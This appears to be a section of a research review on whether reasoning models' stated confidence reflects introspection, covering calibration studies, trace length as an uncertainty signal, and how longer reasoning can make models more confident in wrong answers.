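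Suppose a model is asked for the organist's birth year. It writes that he was born in 1843, then that it might have been 1845, then that 1843 fits better with his first post. If it then states 60% confidence, that figure may draw on something in the model's memory that the trace doesn't show. It may also be based on the two competing dates and the lack of firm evidence for either, which anyone reading the trace could use in the same way.

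### Ratings before and after reasoning

In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma varied how long DeepSeek R1-32B reasoned before rating its answers to 270 questions from five datasets. Some questions needed reasoning and others only a simple fact. Without any reasoning, the model's stated confidence contained little information about whether it was right. As they forced it to reason longer, its confidence became almost as reliable as semantic entropy, even on the simple facts. They then gave only the reasoning to a separate model, whose ratings were similar to DeepSeek's and about as reliable. They conclude that the stated confidence largely summarises the range of answers that came up during the reasoning.

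That would explain why the ratings approached semantic entropy, which also measures how much a model's answers vary. It also fits Kadavath and colleagues' finding that models judged an answer more accurately when the prompt listed other answers they had sampled, since a reasoning model can write such a list itself.

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families on six sets of questions. Each model answered, assessed its confidence step by step, and chose one of ten ratings. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. On trivia, for example, GLM-Z1 had a calibration error of 0.029 and an AUROC of 0.777, compared with 0.084 and 0.675 for its ordinary counterpart, though their accuracy was almost the same. The total of 33 may need correcting, because the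 main tables give identical figures for QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode.

Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to "slow thinking", meaning exploring alternatives, checking answers and backtracking. In their example, the model's answer is Cleisthenes throughout, but its confidence rises when the reasoning mentions that he created the council of 500, falls when it introduces Pericles as an alternative, and rises again when it rules Pericles out. When the researchers cut traces short at various points and asked for a rating, the reasoning models' calibration improved steadily with the length of the trace kept. Ordinary models showed no such trend, but they did improve when the prompt included three examples of slow thinking, so the benefit doesn't depend on special training.

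The researchers tested which parts of the reasoning affected the confidence rating. They edited R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's reasoning traces on NonambigQA, a set of factual questions with unambiguous answers, and asked the model to rate its confidence again.

| Reasoning the model had | Calibration error, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | Calibration error, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
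| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No explicit assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No phrases such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing the alternatives raised the calibration error to about the level seen without reasoning. Removing the explicit assessment of confidence had little effect on that error, so Yoon and colleagues conclude that good ratings come from thinking about the question rather than about confidence. The AUROC figures support this less clearly, because on NonambigQA, AUROC fell slightly further without the explicit assessment than without the alternatives. The alternatives seem mainly to stop the model from rating everything too high.

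Removing the hedging phrases made the model overconfident but better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which suggests that it had given some of those phrases too much weight. These edits show that the rating depends on the text, but not that it depends only on the text, because changing the text also changes every activation the network computes from it.

Calibration didn't reliably improve when Yoon and colleagues made models keep reasoning by adding "Wait" to the end of finished traces. Podolak and Verma started from no reasoning at all, so their gains may come from letting a model reason until more reasoning stops helping.

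### Solving the problem in order to rate it

Moran and Whiting interpret such results differently. In their study of 20 models, the only apparent sign of self-knowledge was on the MATH problems, in pairs of one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model. The median tau was 0.129 in these pairs, but smaller and not statistically significant in pairs of the same type.

On many of the problems behind the high values, the reasoning model had solved the problem before saying whether it could. Moran and Whiting detected this with a score based on phrases announcing a solution, mathematical notation, signs of calculation, numbered steps and length. They see solving the problem first as computation rather than introspection, and say the lack of a significant result between two reasoning models is to be expected if both are computing.

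That last step is doubtful. If each model's attempt shows whether that model can solve the problem, the difference between two models' confidence should still predict the difference in their results. A simpler explanation is that the reasoning models rarely differed in confidence, which left little to compare. Moran and Whiting note that nearly all the models were uniformly overconfident on MATH. Moran and Whiting's result is good evidence that the apparent self-knowledge came from attempting the problem, but it is not good evidence that attempts reveal nothing specific to the model.

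Attempting a question can reasonably be treated as a legitimate way for a model to learn whether it can answer it. People who want to know whether they can solve a crossword clue usually try it. The attempt also provides evidence about the model itself. On a general estimate of difficulty, the organist question would be hard for everyone, but a trace in which the model quickly recalls his biography is evidence about this model in particular. Users who want to know whether to trust an answer have no reason to object to a confidence rating based on the model's working.

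One reason to exclude reasoning before the rating is practical. A company might use a small model for easy questions and pass the rest to an expensive one. If the small model has to solve each question to find out whether it can, the company has already paid for the attempt it wanted to avoid. Moran and Whiting are also looking for the ability to assess one's capabilities without exercising them. If a model solves the problem first, its rating is a retrospective judgement, even if it was prompted for a prospective one.

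Moran and Whiting had hoped that reasoning training would produce this ability, since knowing which techniques one can carry out helps solve problems. They suspect that the usual rewards discourage it. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a model with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know", so recognising that a problem is beyond it never raises its score.

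The two definitions of introspection lead to different conclusions here, as they did for temperature. A rating based on the trace could meet Comșa and Shanahan's standard, because the model's internal state shapes the trace and the trace shapes the rating. It would fail Song and colleagues' standard if a third party could draw the same conclusion from the same trace with no more computation. Some companies hide their models' traces, so a user may not have that evidence, but this is because of the product's design, not how the model knows itself. The trace is therefore a reasonable basis for a rating, but a test of introspection should either prevent the model from reasoning before it rates or give the third party the trace as well.

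### Evidence the rating leaves unused

If stated confidence summarized the reasoning trace well, simple features of the trace would add no information to it. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) tested the simplest feature, length, treating a shorter trace as a sign of higher confidence. They used six reasoning models built on versions of Qwen 2.5, ten datasets and three ways of asking for confidence. On average, the AUROC for trace length was within 0.02 to 0.03 of the AUROC for stated confidence.

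Stated confidence and trace length were only loosely correlated, so the researchers put them on a common scale and added them. For the four larger models, the sum did better than either measure alone in 110 of 120 cases. At a given level of stated confidence, a longer trace still tended to mean a greater chance of error, so the models' ratings did not capture all the evidence available from trace length.

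Reasoning length remained informative after Devic and colleagues controlled for difficulty, so it reflects more than how hard the question is. They link it to "forking" tokens, words such as "maybe" and "wait" at which many continuations are likely. Counting only the token with the highest average entropy also worked well. A reader can count such words in the text, but identifying which words to count requires measuring the model's probabilities first.

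Other visible clues are less consistent. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), a comparison of people and reasoning models, found more hedging words in wrong attempts than in correct ones of the same length, but the difference was statistically significant on only one of its two task sets. *SELFDOUBT* proposes weighing expressions of doubt against explicit self-checking, partly because length and stated confidence work well for some models and poorly for others. In Moran and Whiting's data, a classifier trained on text about mathematics performed close to chance on factual recall, as did one trained on factual recall when tested on mathematics.

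Devic and colleagues believe that the length of a model's output, which anyone with the text can measure, becomes informative only after reasoning training. Althoubi (2026) disputes this in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. Qwen3 can run with reasoning on or off, so the two modes can be compared using identical weights. On open-ended mathematics, length was equally informative in both modes, and the highest AUROC in the study, 0.965, came from a model with no reasoning training. Althoubi thinks the format of the answers explains the disagreement.

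### How longer reasoning can strengthen a mistake

A model that bases its confidence on its reasoning trace will be misled when the trace makes a wrong answer look well supported. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On GPQA's science questions, which longer reasoning can help solve, going from low to high effort raised average accuracy by 10.8% and reduced calibration error by 5.5%. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, which longer reasoning can't supply if the model never learned them. There, accuracy rose only slightly and calibration error rose by much more.

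The researchers also looked at the questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Calibration error on these rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so calibration error equals the average stated confidence, and the increase means that both models became more confident in their wrong answers.

Even a well-calibrated model can become more confident on questions it gets wrong. Suppose a model has no idea which of four options is right, so it states 25% confidence and is right 25% of the time. After reasoning, it states 70% and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated both times, yet its confidence has risen by 45 points on the questions it gets wrong both times. The SimpleQA result is better evidence of a fault, since confidence there outran accuracy over the whole set.

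Two other studies suggest how reasoning could have this effect. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) cut off traces by DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 8B at different points and sampled eight continuations from each point. The entropy of the answers fell as the reasoning went on and ended low whether the final answer was right or wrong.

Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If a model gives n wrong answers, and n_a of them are the particular answer a, the chance that two of them match is

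C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

If four of five wrong answers are identical, C is 12/20, or 0.6. If all five differ, C is 0. On 500 competition problems, Qwen3 8B's average C was 0.379 with reasoning off and 0.509 with it on. C was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five datasets. Nine of these could be repeated using only problems on which both modes made at least two errors, and C rose in all nine, so the harder mix of problems that the reasoning mode gets wrong doesn't explain the increase.

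Reasoning makes a model wrong less often but more consistent when it is wrong, so checking whether its answers agree becomes a less reliable way to detect errors. In the 8B model, a higher log probability for the answer predicted that it was correct with reasoning off, but that it was wrong with reasoning on.

### What a reader of the trace would miss

A hidden signal would be detectable only if the model rated its answers more accurately than a reader who has the question, the answer and the whole trace. In the organist example, a reader who sees the model hesitate between 1843 and 1845 might reasonably give the answer a 50% chance of being right. But the model may have given 1843 a probability of 0.9 when it wrote it, which the reader can't see. If the model states 85% in such cases and is right 85% of the time, its rating draws on information that isn't in the text.

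The reader can't be a copy of the same model, because a transformer given the same text computes the same activations. Mei and colleagues gave a trace to a fresh session of the model that had written it, in some versions with instructions to look for flaws. One model had answered 1961, with 75% confidence, when asked what year Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from Richard Serra (the right answer was 1969). In the fresh session, the model identified the reasoning as resting on guesses from the artists' biographies and lowered the figure to 20%. The second rating was better calibrated for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worse for Claude. The experiment is evidence that the first rating didn't account for weaknesses visible in the trace, but it doesn't test for privileged access, because both sessions drew on the same knowledge and had different instructions.

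A different model is a true outsider, but it may know the answer itself. The crossed comparison used for predicting errors controls for this. Two models of similar ability would each write traces, train on the same number of marked examples, and then rate both sets of traces. A hidden signal would help each model only with its own traces. Researchers could also check whether adding the model's rating improves the reader's predictions.

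Token probabilities are the obvious place to look for such a signal, since they don't appear in the text. According to *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025), a model's average confidence in its tokens separates correct from incorrect reasoning. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses features such as slope to describe how uncertainty changes over a trace. Across five models and two sets of mathematical and logical problems, these features predicted correctness with an AUROC of up to 0.807. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) isolates the signal further by giving its classifier only the sequence of token confidences.

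However, even a bare sequence of numbers can reveal how long the trace was. *U-Space* (2026) reports that the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) tested whether length explains one popular measure, the lowest average confidence over any stretch of 2,048 tokens. It used 16 traces from a small open reasoning model for each of 500 mathematics problems. Length alone ranked the traces at least as well, and the measure contained no information about correctness once length was taken into account. This is partly because confidence drifts slowly up and down, so a longer trace will usually reach a lower minimum by chance. Wrong traces did show slightly more rapid fluctuation from token to token, which length didn't explain, but the effect was too weak to be useful.

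That audit covers only one small model and one way of summarising token confidence, so other measures may still contain information that a reader doesn't have. None of this work shows that a model uses such information when it states its confidence. In Kumaran and colleagues' tests, Magistral Small could still rate its confidence without the signal stored after its answer.

Podolak and Verma's comparison comes closest to the test needed, and their reader did about as well as the model. But 270 questions are too few to rule out a small advantage for the model. If half the answers were right and the AUROC was 0.75, its standard error would be about 0.03. Ashuach and colleagues found a private advantage on disputed factual questions, but it was mostly about that size or smaller, so a comparison like this could easily miss it.
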